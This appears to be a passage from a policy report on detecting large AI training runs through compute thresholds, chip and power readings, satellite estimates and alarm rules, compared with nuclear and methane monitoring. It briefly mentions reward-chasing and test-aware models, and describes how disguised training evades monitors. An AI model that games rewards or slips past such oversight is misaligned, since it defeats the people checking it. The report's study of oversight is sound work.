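On 4 December, McCandlish disclosed that most of this year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which challenged compute thresholds even more directly. He added that outsiders had often overestimated the compute used to train Claude, so any monitor relying on their estimates would have tended to overstate the size of Anthropic's training runs.

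The likely reason is that analysts can estimate a developer's total compute but not how much of it went into one model. Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Running together at 35% utilisation, they would have reached 10^26 FLOP in about 34 hours and 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP, or 64 times the threshold, in 90 days. Anthropic evidently used most of its compute for things other than training a single model.

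According to 凤凰网, Kaplan wrote in his post that algorithmic progress had become the main source of new capability. He thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, however fast its research went.

A very large run can also produce a model that isn't the best. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest run on Epoch AI's list in mid-2026. Yet it scores 2.51 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, the same as OpenAI's o3 and below GPT-5's 2.65.

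These cases show that differences between developers' methods can outweigh large differences in training compute. Compute can still matter, since the scaling laws could still hold for any one set of algorithms. Frontier models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP are the ones that a first filter most needs to catch.

### How a fixed threshold ages

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same capability as before. Ho and colleagues estimated that it was improving about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed after t years is the original amount divided by 6^t.

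Suppose that a certain capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. The chip numbers below assume a 90-day run at 35% utilisation, and the power figures use the same rule of thumb as the earlier example:

| Years from now | Compute for the same capability | H100-equivalents needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 18,600 | 26 MW |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 3,100 | 4.3 MW |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 520 | 0.7 MW |
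| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 86 | 0.1 MW |

After one year, the run would fall well below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. After two, it would fall below 10^25 FLOP and need fewer chips than the roughly 760 H100s at which the new US export rule applies. After three, it would fit on about eleven ordinary eight-chip servers.

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, as Anthropic recommends, would offset only about 15 months of such efficiency gains. To keep up, a regulator would have to cut the threshold by about 14% every month. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the same cut would offset about 25 months of gains.

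The sixfold estimate predates METR's findings, so it could be too low for the leading developers now, but it could also be too high for small clusters. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some innovations help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his invented example, a design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. A developer with 86 chips might therefore gain much less from a new method than a developer with 100,000, and the last rows of the table may come true later than calculated.

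Developers also improve at different rates, since the best methods are often secret. In IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, McCandlish says that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data. If he is right, the threshold has become outdated faster for Anthropic than for the others, so a single number would be too high for one company and about right for another.

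There are also reasons to raise thresholds. Heim and Koessler found that the compute used for large models had been growing about fourfold a year, and cheaper chips let more developers reach any given amount. A fixed threshold can therefore catch more and more unremarkable models while still missing some of the most capable ones. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but increase misses.

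Heim and Koessler discuss "effective compute", which adjusts the raw FLOP count for better algorithms. A run of 10^26 FLOP with methods six times as efficient would count as 6 × 10^26. Effective compute would be a better guide to capability but much harder to measure, because an outside monitor would need to know how efficient the developer's methods were. Anthropic redacted this kind of information from METR's report.

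### Reinforcement learning and the dispute over loss

In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, because the known scaling laws described pretraining and later stages usually took about 1% as much compute. The highest figure they knew of for a general-purpose model was 14%. They knew that improvements made after pretraining, using little compute, could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but they considered it impractical to recount compute every time someone adjusted a finished model.

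That advice is out of date because developers now put far more compute into reinforcement learning, and a count that leaves it out would miss much of the compute that makes a model capable. The preamble to the EU's AI Act suggests counting all compute used to improve a model before release, including compute used to generate synthetic training data. A full count would reduce the problem, but a monitor would still need to recognise reinforcement learning when it happened.

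The same gap is central to why OpenAI and Anthropic disagree over pretraining loss as a speed limit. Pachocki argues in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that new capabilities mostly come from better pretraining and that loss is the best single measure of it. Benchmarks become too easy after a few years, whereas OpenAI has been able to use loss since its early models. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so it could give warning of capabilities that nobody has tested for yet.

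OpenAI reports loss as log-perplexity, which falls as a model gives a higher probability to the correct next word-piece. Assuming natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 means that it typically gave the correct word-piece a probability of 37%, and GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 corresponds to 40%. A model with a loss of about 0.76, or a probability of 47%, began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, where the probability would be about 50%. 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI's best unreleased model was already at 0.732 in November.

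Pachocki admits that nobody knew in advance which capabilities would appear at which loss. So even with an exact forecast of a model's loss from its compute, a regulator couldn't tell from the forecast what the model would be able to do.

Kaplan's main objection, that reinforcement learning can raise capability without changing the loss, rests on figures from both companies, which 凤凰网 reproduces. The two companies measure loss on different text, so a reader can compare losses only within one company:

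| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

On Anthropic's capability scores, OpenAI's models gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, while their loss barely changed. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3. Anthropic was scoring a competitor's models, but Ho and colleagues also rank them in the order GPT-4o (1.77), GPT-4.5 (2.09), o1 (2.28) and o3 (2.51).

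Capability can also fail to keep pace with compute. 凤凰网 cites a METR analysis from 24 November that found OpenAI's loss had been falling about 4 to 10 times as fast since the start of 2026, with no comparable acceleration in its capability scores. Pachocki attributes the faster fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation.

Kaplan also warns that developers could easily make their loss look worse to stay within a limit. They could change how the learning rate declines at the end of training or add a second training objective, and customers wouldn't notice because they don't choose models by their loss. To lower a capability score, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor would be more likely to catch that lie than a manipulated loss.

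A limit that covers only pretraining might also push developers towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. A badly designed reward can teach a model to chase high scores instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger recent models misbehaved less than its smaller ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour, against 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

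Pachocki concedes in his post that one weakness of the measure is its failure to register chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. He also wanted limits on other measurements, and Kaplan would keep loss as an early-warning signal, so they disagree mostly about how much to rely on it.

An outside monitor would also need access to the model to measure its loss. OpenAI's test set is its private code. According to thezvi, Microsoft could report a comparable figure of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because OpenAI let it use the test set. Microsoft also uses the same tokeniser (the software that splits text into word-pieces) as OpenAI, which most competitors don't. Compute is a weaker guide to capability than loss combined with capability tests, but it's the only one of these measures that a cloud provider or chip owner could check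 without seeing the model.

### Compute spent at inference

A finished model can also do more if it gets more compute per use. Reasoning models such as o1 and o3 write long chains of steps before they answer, and developers can use more compute by letting them write longer chains or by running many copies at once.

Inference compute is easy to estimate. A model uses about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (word-piece), a third of what training takes. If it uses a trillion parameters per token, a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP, and an answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes 2 × 10^17. The second answer uses a hundred times as much compute and may be far better, but the model's training compute is the same in both cases.

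Ten thousand copies of this model, each writing 10 million tokens a day, would use 2 × 10^23 FLOP a day. Even if a regulator counted all of it towards a training threshold, the copies would take 500 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. A breakdown of chip-hours by use would give a monitor a much better chance of detecting them.

Inference settings also complicate comparisons between models. Anthropic reports a score of 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 176.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But it tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration, so the difference in settings may explain part of the three-point gap.

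### Compute as a ceiling

A common argument is that compute is still scarce and nobody can do much frontier research without it. Kaplan agrees that compute is perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. On this view, an actor's compute capacity limits what it can do, even if it doesn't predict what the actor will do.

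A training run cannot use more compute than the number of chips times their peak speed times the available time. For a large developer, this limit is very high. Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 would have allowed a run at least 64 times as large as most of those behind its 2026 models.

The ceiling on capability is less certain because it depends on the actor's algorithms. A group with 760 H100s could do about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP of training in a year at 35% utilisation. If its methods were two years behind the leaders', and the sixfold annual rate held, the result would match what a leader could do with less than 5 × 10^23. If it had stolen the leaders' methods, it could use most of the 1.7 × 10^25 effectively, subject to Davidson's point about scale. The same chips could therefore provide effective compute that differs by a factor of up to 36, and a chip count wouldn't show which case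 applied. An actor that stole or downloaded a finished model could avoid the training ceiling.

Compute is far from sufficient to produce a leading model. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) says that developing one costs billions of dollars and that only five companies have been able to afford it, and judges that three of the five have little to show for the money. One of the three is Meta, whose AI laboratory had about 84% as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates. OpenAI had 46% more than Anthropic, yet its best released model now scores slightly lower than Anthropic's on Anthropic's index.

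The final run can account for only a small share of a developer's multibillion-dollar bill. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 40 million H100-hours, or roughly $80 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Most of the rest presumably pays for research, including failed experiments. This is consistent with Olmo 3, where development work took 82% of the GPU-hours. A newcomer with enough chips for one good run would therefore still lack most of what the leaders have paid for, unless it could copy their results.

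Capacity should therefore limit the speed of research more than it limits any single run. Under Tadepalli's equation, a developer with the same labour but a tenth of the research compute would still progress at 35% of the speed, so having less compute slows research, but less than proportionally. The effect should grow as AI does more of the research, because AI researchers also run on chips. If AI did all the research, and the number of AI researchers were proportional to the available compute, a tenth of the compute would also mean a tenth of the labour, and research would progress at a tenth of the speed.

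## Setting an alarm: baselines, false alarms and delay

Capacity estimates, usage reports and chip readings become a warning only when someone has decided in advance which values should trigger action. An alarm might go off when a quantity passes a fixed threshold, when it departs from its usual trend, or when the compute in use doesn't match what the operator declared.

| Alarm rule | What it catches | What it misses | Effect of steep normal growth |
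|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Very large jobs, whoever runs them | Capable models trained with less compute | More alarms every year |
| Departure from trend | Sudden build-ups | Growth that speeds up gradually | Real changes take months to stand out |
| Mismatch with a declaration | Undeclared work at a monitored site, even if it is small | Dangerous work that the operator declared, and sites nobody knows about | Little, if operators keep their declarations current |

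### Choosing what sets off the alarm

A fixed threshold is the easiest rule to state and check, but as AI compute grows, it catches more and more models and becomes closer to a registration system than an alarm. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) assumed that AI compute would grow about fourfold a year and be divided among large and small models in roughly the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. When they wrote, about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP and two were above 10^26. By the end of 2028, they expected 165 above the lower threshold (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above the higher one (45 to 148).

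They also tried a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. By their median forecast, a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the record would catch 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, so the regulator's workload would stay fairly steady. But one developer could raise the threshold for everyone by training a single enormous model. With Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP as the record, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. backslashN quotes Anthropic as adding that many of its 2026 models used "considerably less" than 10^26 FLOP, so a moving threshold might well have missed some of them too.

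A trend alarm needs enough data from both before and after a change. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in its capabilities index to April 2024, and METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete shows a similar acceleration in October 2024. Epoch's finding uses data through November 2025, 19 months after the acceleration it identifies. Some of that gap may only reflect when somebody did the analysis, but nobody could have been confident of a new trend after one or two model releases. If a monitor refits its trend every quarter, a developer that speeds up a little each quarter also keeps shifting the baseline.

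Comparing declared with observed use does not require a trend. In Kimpson's experiment on one H200, an alarm started when three of five consecutive windows of the current recording looked unlike the declared work. Requiring two of three windows, or five of five, did not change the number of training bursts detected.

The recordings of normal work mattered much more. Kimpson used some of them to define normal readings for the monitor and others to set the alarm level. In one test, the first group contained no idle time but the second did. The monitor therefore treated idle readings as abnormal, which pushed the alarm level up. It then missed all 188 bursts of training and raised no false alarms, so it would have seemed to an inspector to be working perfectly.

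Kimpson suggests checking the monitor by running known training jobs. The working monitor flagged all the windows of known training, and the faulty one flagged 0.17%. This check catches gross failures, but a monitor that passes it can still miss training mixed with other work. The recordings should also cover several days. When Kimpson used recordings from only a few minutes of a single job, the monitor flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

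Chip readings cannot verify some declarations. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic has promised not to use a new frontier model for capability research until 14 days after training it, with an exemption for safety and security work. AI agents doing either safety or capability research may look like ordinary inference, so someone would have to read the job records to tell them apart.

### When a site seems to have doubled

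Suppose that a satellite-based estimate of a site's capacity is twice as high as the previous one. Epoch AI's estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. Assume that the errors are independent and that their logarithms follow a normal distribution:

standard deviation of one log error = ln(1.4) ÷ 1.28 ≈ 0.263

standard deviation of the log ratio of two estimates = 0.263 × √2 ≈ 0.371

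95% range of the ratio = e^(±1.96 × 0.371), or a factor of about 2.1 either way

A second estimate of an unchanged site would therefore be at least double the first about 3% of the time. Epoch AI's database has 99 sites, so analysts who re-estimated all of them from scratch would expect about three false doublings.

The record for compute at a single site doubles every seven months, so even a real doubling may be normal. If a site starts on that trend and then grows twice as fast, doubling every three and a half months, it has twice the expected compute after seven months. That is still inside the 95% range, so the monitor would need slightly longer to distinguish the site from an ordinary leading one.

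Assuming independent errors is too pessimistic for repeated estimates of one site. If analysts overestimate the capacity of a cooling unit by 20% in March, they will probably do the same in June, and the error cancels out when they compare the two. If shared errors account for 80% of the variance (an assumption for illustration), the 95% range shrinks to a factor of about 1.4, and the fast-growing site stands out after a little over three months. Analysts should therefore use the same method for both dates, recalculating the old estimate if the method changes.

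### False alerts when training is rare

A classifier that is usually right can still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a cloud provider runs 10,000 jobs, 1% of them are training, and the classifier is right 98.2% of the time on both training and other jobs. It flags 98 of the 100 training jobs but also 178 of the other 9,900, so only 36% of the 276 alerts are correct.

The same 10,000 jobs would produce 99 correct alerts and 303 false ones at the error rates Rahman and Tajdari measured separately for training and other work. In their tests, 97.4% of the alerts were correct, mainly because most of the recordings were of training. If only one job in a thousand were training, about 5% of alerts would be correct, even with 98.2% accuracy on both kinds of job. Undeclared frontier training runs would presumably be much rarer than that.

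The classifier outputs a probability, so its user can choose how high that probability must be to trigger an alert. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to choose a low cut-off and accept more false alerts, and a cloud provider to choose a higher one to avoid bothering customers. The same job could therefore trigger an alert for the regulator but not for the provider, even if neither has made a mistake.

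Checking a site repeatedly creates more chances for a false alarm. The power-meter method that Kimpson and colleagues simulated has a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute reading. With 288 readings a day, it would raise about three false alarms a day at an innocent data centre.

To reduce this, they combined the readings. The software compares each new reading with 5,000 simulated readings from a data centre that has no large training run, and calculates p, roughly the share that look at least as much like training. It then converts p into a score:

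score = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

The software multiplies the scores and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A reading in the top 1% has a score of 5, so five in a row would trigger the alarm after 25 minutes. A middling reading has a score of about 0.7, which lowers the product, so one odd reading doesn't have a lasting effect.

In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this rule produced three false alarms. When the operator used the most effective disguise tested, the rule caught 44% of runs within the first hour and 87% within a day. Waiting a few hours therefore makes detection more reliable, and that delay is short for a run that lasts months. But restarting the test every day at 99 sites would produce about 36 false alarms a year at the intended rate of one per thousand tests. The calculation also assumes that false readings are independent, whereas at a real site one unusual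 background job might distort the readings for weeks.

### Seventeen days and a quarterly report

The example cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents passes 10^26 FLOP on the 17th day of a 90-day run, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 35% utilisation. Suppose its operator reports quarterly and has 30 days after the quarter ends to file.

The notice arrives around day 47 if the run crosses the threshold just before the quarter ends, and around day 138, seven weeks after the model is finished, if it crosses just after. The average is about day 92. Chip-sales data usually take about a quarter to appear, and with that delay they would arrive on day 108 at the earliest. A weekly report filed within two days would arrive by day 26, with at least 64 days of training left.

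Quarterly data can still give early notice of construction. An analyst who checked a satellite image of Colossus 2 every quarter and took 30 days to report would have reported any visible work within about four months of its start, possibly two months before SemiAnalysis counted the chillers there. Most sites take longer to build than Colossus 2. At Ajman, the first phase was due to be finished 26 months after groundbreaking. But a developer that rents an existing cluster, as Anthropic did at Colossus 1, doesn't have to build anything, so a monitor would need the rental agreement or the provider's customer records.

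More frequent checks cost more. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the cost of most checks rises roughly in proportion to their speed. They also point out that saving a few hours helps little if officials then spend days asking for explanations and deciding what to do. Kimpson's monitor usually raised the alarm within three seconds, but a regulator that met once a month to review alerts would lose nearly all of that advantage.

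### Combining sources

A second check can remove most false alerts if its mistakes differ from those of the first. Suppose the provider runs a second, independent test on the 276 flagged jobs, and this test is also 98.2% accurate. About 96 of the 98 real training jobs pass both tests, but only three of the 178 false alerts do. The second test also misses two real training jobs that the first one caught.

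If the second test makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, all 178 false alerts remain. Partial overlap is more realistic. For example, large batches of inference that repeat in a steady cycle might trigger false alerts from both a chip classifier and a power meter. If such jobs caused half of the false alerts, about 91 would remain after the second test, and nearly half of all remaining alerts would be false.

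Capacity estimates work similarly. Averaging two independent estimates of a site would narrow the 80% range from a factor of 1.4 to about 1.27. But estimates for different sites share assumptions. Epoch AI assumes that a company keeps new chips in a warehouse for one quarter. If a company kept them there for two, the estimates for all its new sites could assume newer chips than the ones in use, and all be too high. Adding more sites to the total also doesn't average out an error in the standard allowance for networking and other equipment, and a second analyst who used the same allowance would appear to confirm a wrong answer.

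Baker and colleagues recommend several complete layers of verification, each relying on different assumptions. The layers include security features inside the chips, sensors outside them, staff interviews and whistleblower programmes. Interviews and whistleblower programmes rely on staff who know about a violation and are willing to report it, and a large AI project typically has hundreds of employees. An engineer's report of a secret run and an unexplained rise in power use are stronger evidence together than two analyses of the same power reading, because they are more independent. They would be less independent if a published power estimate had made the engineer suspicious.

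### Responding to an alert

The possible recipients of an alert have very different powers:

| Recipient | What they could check | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Customer's identity, chip-hours and chip readings | Question the customer or cut off access |
| Embedded evaluator | Job records and internal systems | Report an incident |
| European Commission | Training records that a developer must keep | Demand documents or impose fines |
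| The public | Satellite images, permits and company accounts | Ask questions and publicise discrepancies |

The provider is probably the fastest, but it may not want to offend a large customer, and a company that runs its own data centres has no outside provider. Embedded evaluators could help there. Anthropic plans to give them access comparable to that of its internal risk-assessment teams and says they will report incidents, but neither gives them authority to stop a training run.

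Baker and colleagues suggest escalating in steps when evidence is ambiguous. The investigator would first ask for an explanation, then concentrate inspections, interviews and technical tests on the suspicious site. If doubts remained, they could ask for more intrusive access, including direct inspection of code. In extreme cases the operator would have to switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. Governments could also impose partial penalties, so that a developer couldn't escape punishment for a serious violation by breaking it into many ambiguous ones.

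The early steps are reasonable even if the alarm is often wrong. With 98 correct alerts and 178 false ones, automatically stopping every flagged job would interrupt nearly two other jobs for each training job. At the earlier assumed price of $2 per H100-hour, switching off the example cluster for three days would waste about $14 million of computing. That loss might be acceptable after several independent signs of a dangerous run, but it would be hard to justify after one classifier alert. Even a correct alert shows only that the chips are training something, and that training may be legal.

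A duty to report can also help investigators decide who is responsible. If a provider promptly reports a suspicious job, suspicion falls mainly on its customer. If it doesn't report a job it could easily have seen, it may be complicit. Baker and colleagues apply the same reasoning to governments that fail to report violations by companies on their territory.

It is less clear who would act on an international alarm. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. In its scheme, hidden computing capacity would be monitored or dismantled once found, but the paper analyses only whether the technical measures could work, not the legal and political obstacles. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls and even military attacks as possible responses to a serious violation, and hope that the threat would be enough to deter one.

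### Public or confidential

A public display lets outsiders find mistakes and compare a company's claims with other evidence. It can also encourage others to publish. When Kaplan shared Anthropic's pretraining loss, he wrote that he was "responding in kind" to OpenAI. A confidential report would probably not have prompted the same exchange. A METR staff member, speaking in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, called the data OpenAI had been publishing amazingly valuable to the public.

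The case for secrecy is strongest for live information. The locations of the largest data centres are already public, but a live display of training activity could show a thief or saboteur which building held a valuable unfinished model. Anthropic evidently takes this risk seriously, since its stated reasons for postponing its next pretraining run include better protection against theft.

Publishing the details of the alarm could help people avoid it. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier averaged 95% accuracy on new kinds of disguised training. When the people designing the disguises could study the classifier, detection of new disguises fell to between 43% and 87%. The researchers released it anyway and invited others to look for weaknesses, because it could detect each known disguise once trained on examples. A regulator could publish its general method for the same kind of testing while keeping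 its current settings secret.

A public alarm might also make companies race. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei said Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. If leads are that short, news that a rival had started a 90-day run could give a company a reason to start its own sooner or cut testing. Governments might react similarly to a heat map that showed another country's compute growing fast. Publishing figures after a delay of several months would reduce this pressure, but the public would no longer get an early warning.

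Even with secrecy, companies have an incentive to move work to places that nobody measures, because they have to know the legal thresholds in order to obey them. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite surveillance reliable for sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but less reliable for smaller ones. A site of about that size could still reach 10^25 FLOP in 17 days. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would like to exempt small data centres to keep the burden down. But developers may be able to split one job across several small sites, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute they need.

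Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden sites will be the first part of enforcement to fail as the amount of compute needed shrinks. Tracking new chips from the factory should remain effective for longer, because it doesn't depend on the size of the building that houses them. It would be less useful for chips already sold. Epoch AI's data includes the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips counted. Smaller known companies own some of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten think that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

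A regulator could keep individual alerts confidential and still publish how many it received, how many were false and how long each investigation took. It could also publish the results of tests with known training jobs. Without those results, outsiders couldn't tell whether a year with no alerts meant nothing had happened or the monitor had failed silently, as Kimpson's did.

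## How comparable monitoring systems have performed

No early-warning system based on AI compute use has run long enough for anyone to count its mistakes. Four kinds of warning system that do have such a record are similar enough to compare: nuclear monitoring, satellite alerts for methane leaks, banks' reports on suspicious customers, and the indicators officials use to watch for financial crises.

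### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. The CTBTO, an organisation in Vienna, watches for violations with 321 monitoring stations, according to Defense One's *North Korea Is Testing Not Just Bombs, But the Entire Global Nuclear* (2017). The full design has 170 seismic stations to detect underground explosions, 80 that sample the air for radioactive material, 60 that detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and 11 that detect sound underwater.

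The designers wanted to detect a 1-kiloton explosion, about a fifteenth as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, anywhere in the world. In 2012 the US National Research Council judged that the seismic stations could detect explosions well below that size, as long as the bomb went off in close contact with rock. Setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity could in theory weaken the signal by a factor of up to about 70, but the tester would have to dig the cavity without anyone noticing.

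The CTBTO's monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. At the time of the first, in October 2006, the network of seismic and radioactivity stations was only about 60% complete. The Arms Control Association reports that 22 seismic stations still detected the explosion, which had a magnitude of 4.1. CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* reports that more than 100 stations contributed to the analysis of the largest test, in September 2017. The organisation first put the magnitude at 5.8 and later raised it to 6.1, which doubled the estimated ground motion because magnitude is a logarithmic scale. Even when a very good network correctly detects an event, the first estimate of its size can therefore be off by a factor of two.

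Seismic waves reach the stations within minutes, but they can't show that an explosion was nuclear. To confirm that, the CTBTO has to detect airborne radioactivity, usually xenon gas that has leaked from the test site and drifted to a station. Xenon detected at stations in Japan and Russia confirmed the 2013 test about eight weeks after the explosion. No station found any after the 2009 test. According to Defense One, detection depends largely on whether the cavity created by the explosion leaks or collapses. After the January 2016 test, E-International Relations predicted that the final analysis of air samples would take 50 to 60 days.

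Compute monitoring can similarly show that a large cluster is busy without showing that it is training a model. But a data centre's operator can interfere with readings from its own chips much more easily than North Korea can interfere with an air sampler in Japan.

The network's software makes many more mistakes than its record on North Korea suggests. *Global Seismic Monitoring as Probabilistic Inference* (Arora, Russell and colleagues, 2010) reported that the automatic system missed roughly a third of the seismic events of interest, and about half of the events it reported were spurious. Analysts correct the list by hand before the CTBTO issues its reviewed bulletin. Nearly all the real events are earthquakes, which happen often enough to give the analysts constant practice.

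*The Capability for Seismic Monitoring of the North Korean Test Site* (2007), by the Norwegian seismology institute NORSAR, used recordings of North Korea's 2006 nuclear test to study how well the network could detect future tests. Its method, site-specific threshold monitoring, uses the background noise at each station to calculate the largest explosion that could have gone unnoticed at one site at a given moment. On a day without an alarm, analysts can therefore say that nothing above a certain magnitude happened there. A compute monitor could similarly publish, for each data centre, the largest training run it could have missed in the past month.

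Detecting North Korea's nuclear tests did not stop them. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions five days after the first test, relying partly on North Korea's own announcement, but North Korea tested again in 2009. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would let members demand an on-site inspection, but it has never entered into force because several countries that must ratify it have not done so.

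### Counting plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tries to detect a nuclear weapons programme before it produces a weapon. Its inspectors check that countries with civilian nuclear programmes have not diverted material from them. They compare each site's records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits.

The agency defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount with which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses. It also sets a timeliness goal, the time within which inspectors should detect a diversion:

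| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The goals are shorter for material that a country could turn into a bomb more quickly. A compute monitor could likewise collect daily reports from a cluster that could finish a large run in a week and monthly reports from a much smaller one.

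A significant quantity resembles a compute threshold, but it goes out of date much more slowly. Critics have argued for decades that 8 kg of plutonium is too high, since a skilled designer could make a bomb with less. Even so, the amount needed depends on physics and hasn't been falling sixfold a year, which is the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for the compute needed to reach a given AI capability.

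Large plants are a problem for both kinds of accounting. Suppose that a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about what Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to do, and that inspectors can measure the annual total with a standard error of 1%:

standard error = 8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg, or 10 significant quantities

If false alarms are kept to 5%, the annual balance can detect 95% of diversions only when the missing amount is at least about 3.3 standard errors. That is 263 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs. Inspectors therefore can't rely on the annual balance alone and have to watch the plant while it runs.

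The same calculation for Colossus 2 is also discouraging. At 35% utilisation, its 1,475,000 H100-equivalents could do about 3.2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. A 1% error in the site's compute accounts would be 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for three training runs at the 10^26 threshold.

In January 2003 the Japanese government acknowledged that, after about 25 years of operation, the Tokai reprocessing plant had 206 kg less plutonium than its books showed, or about 25 significant quantities. Nobody found evidence of theft. The explanations were that more plutonium had gone into the waste than expected, some had decayed, and the original estimates of how much was in the spent fuel had been too high.

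The agency's best-known failure was in Iraq. Inspectors regularly visited the country's main nuclear site, Tuwaitha, and in November 1990 they found all the declared reactor fuel in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much broader powers discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The earlier inspectors had been right about the material they checked, but they normally visited only the places that Iraq had declared and so could not tell what was happening elsewhere.

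In 1997 the agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement. Countries that join must declare more of their nuclear activities and give inspectors access to more places, where they can test surfaces for traces of enriched uranium. Training a model leaves no comparable residue in a data centre, so inspectors who arrived afterwards would depend on logs and stored files.

North Korea's case shows that detecting a violation may not be enough to stop it. In 1992, the International Atomic Energy Agency found that samples of North Korea's nuclear waste did not match the country's account of how much plutonium it had separated. The agency demanded access to two undeclared sites in February 1993, and the next month North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A 1994 deal froze its plutonium production for eight years, but the country expelled inspectors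 in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. The warning came about 14 years before the test, far more lead time than any compute monitor is likely to provide.

New AI chips should be easier to track from the factory than nuclear equipment because their production is more concentrated. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the dual-use products that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59.

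### Methane from orbit

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has run the Methane Alert and Response System since 2023. Of the systems compared here, it is most like a proposed compute monitor because it finds industrial sites by satellite, works out who operates them and sends a warning to someone who could act. Methane is a powerful greenhouse gas, and a few very large leaks from oil and gas equipment release much of it.

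The satellites measure sunlight reflected from the ground at the wavelengths that methane absorbs. UNEP's *MARS Frequently Asked Questions* explains that this doesn't work at night or through cloud, and works poorly over water, forests, mountains and the far north. Satellites with a broad view first identify a region with too much methane, and sharper ones then look for the facility responsible. The broad-view satellites can detect individual plumes of more than about 10,000 kg an hour, according to *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, which the International Energy Agency wrote with UNEP's help. At best, the sharper satellites can detect plumes of about 100 kg an hour.

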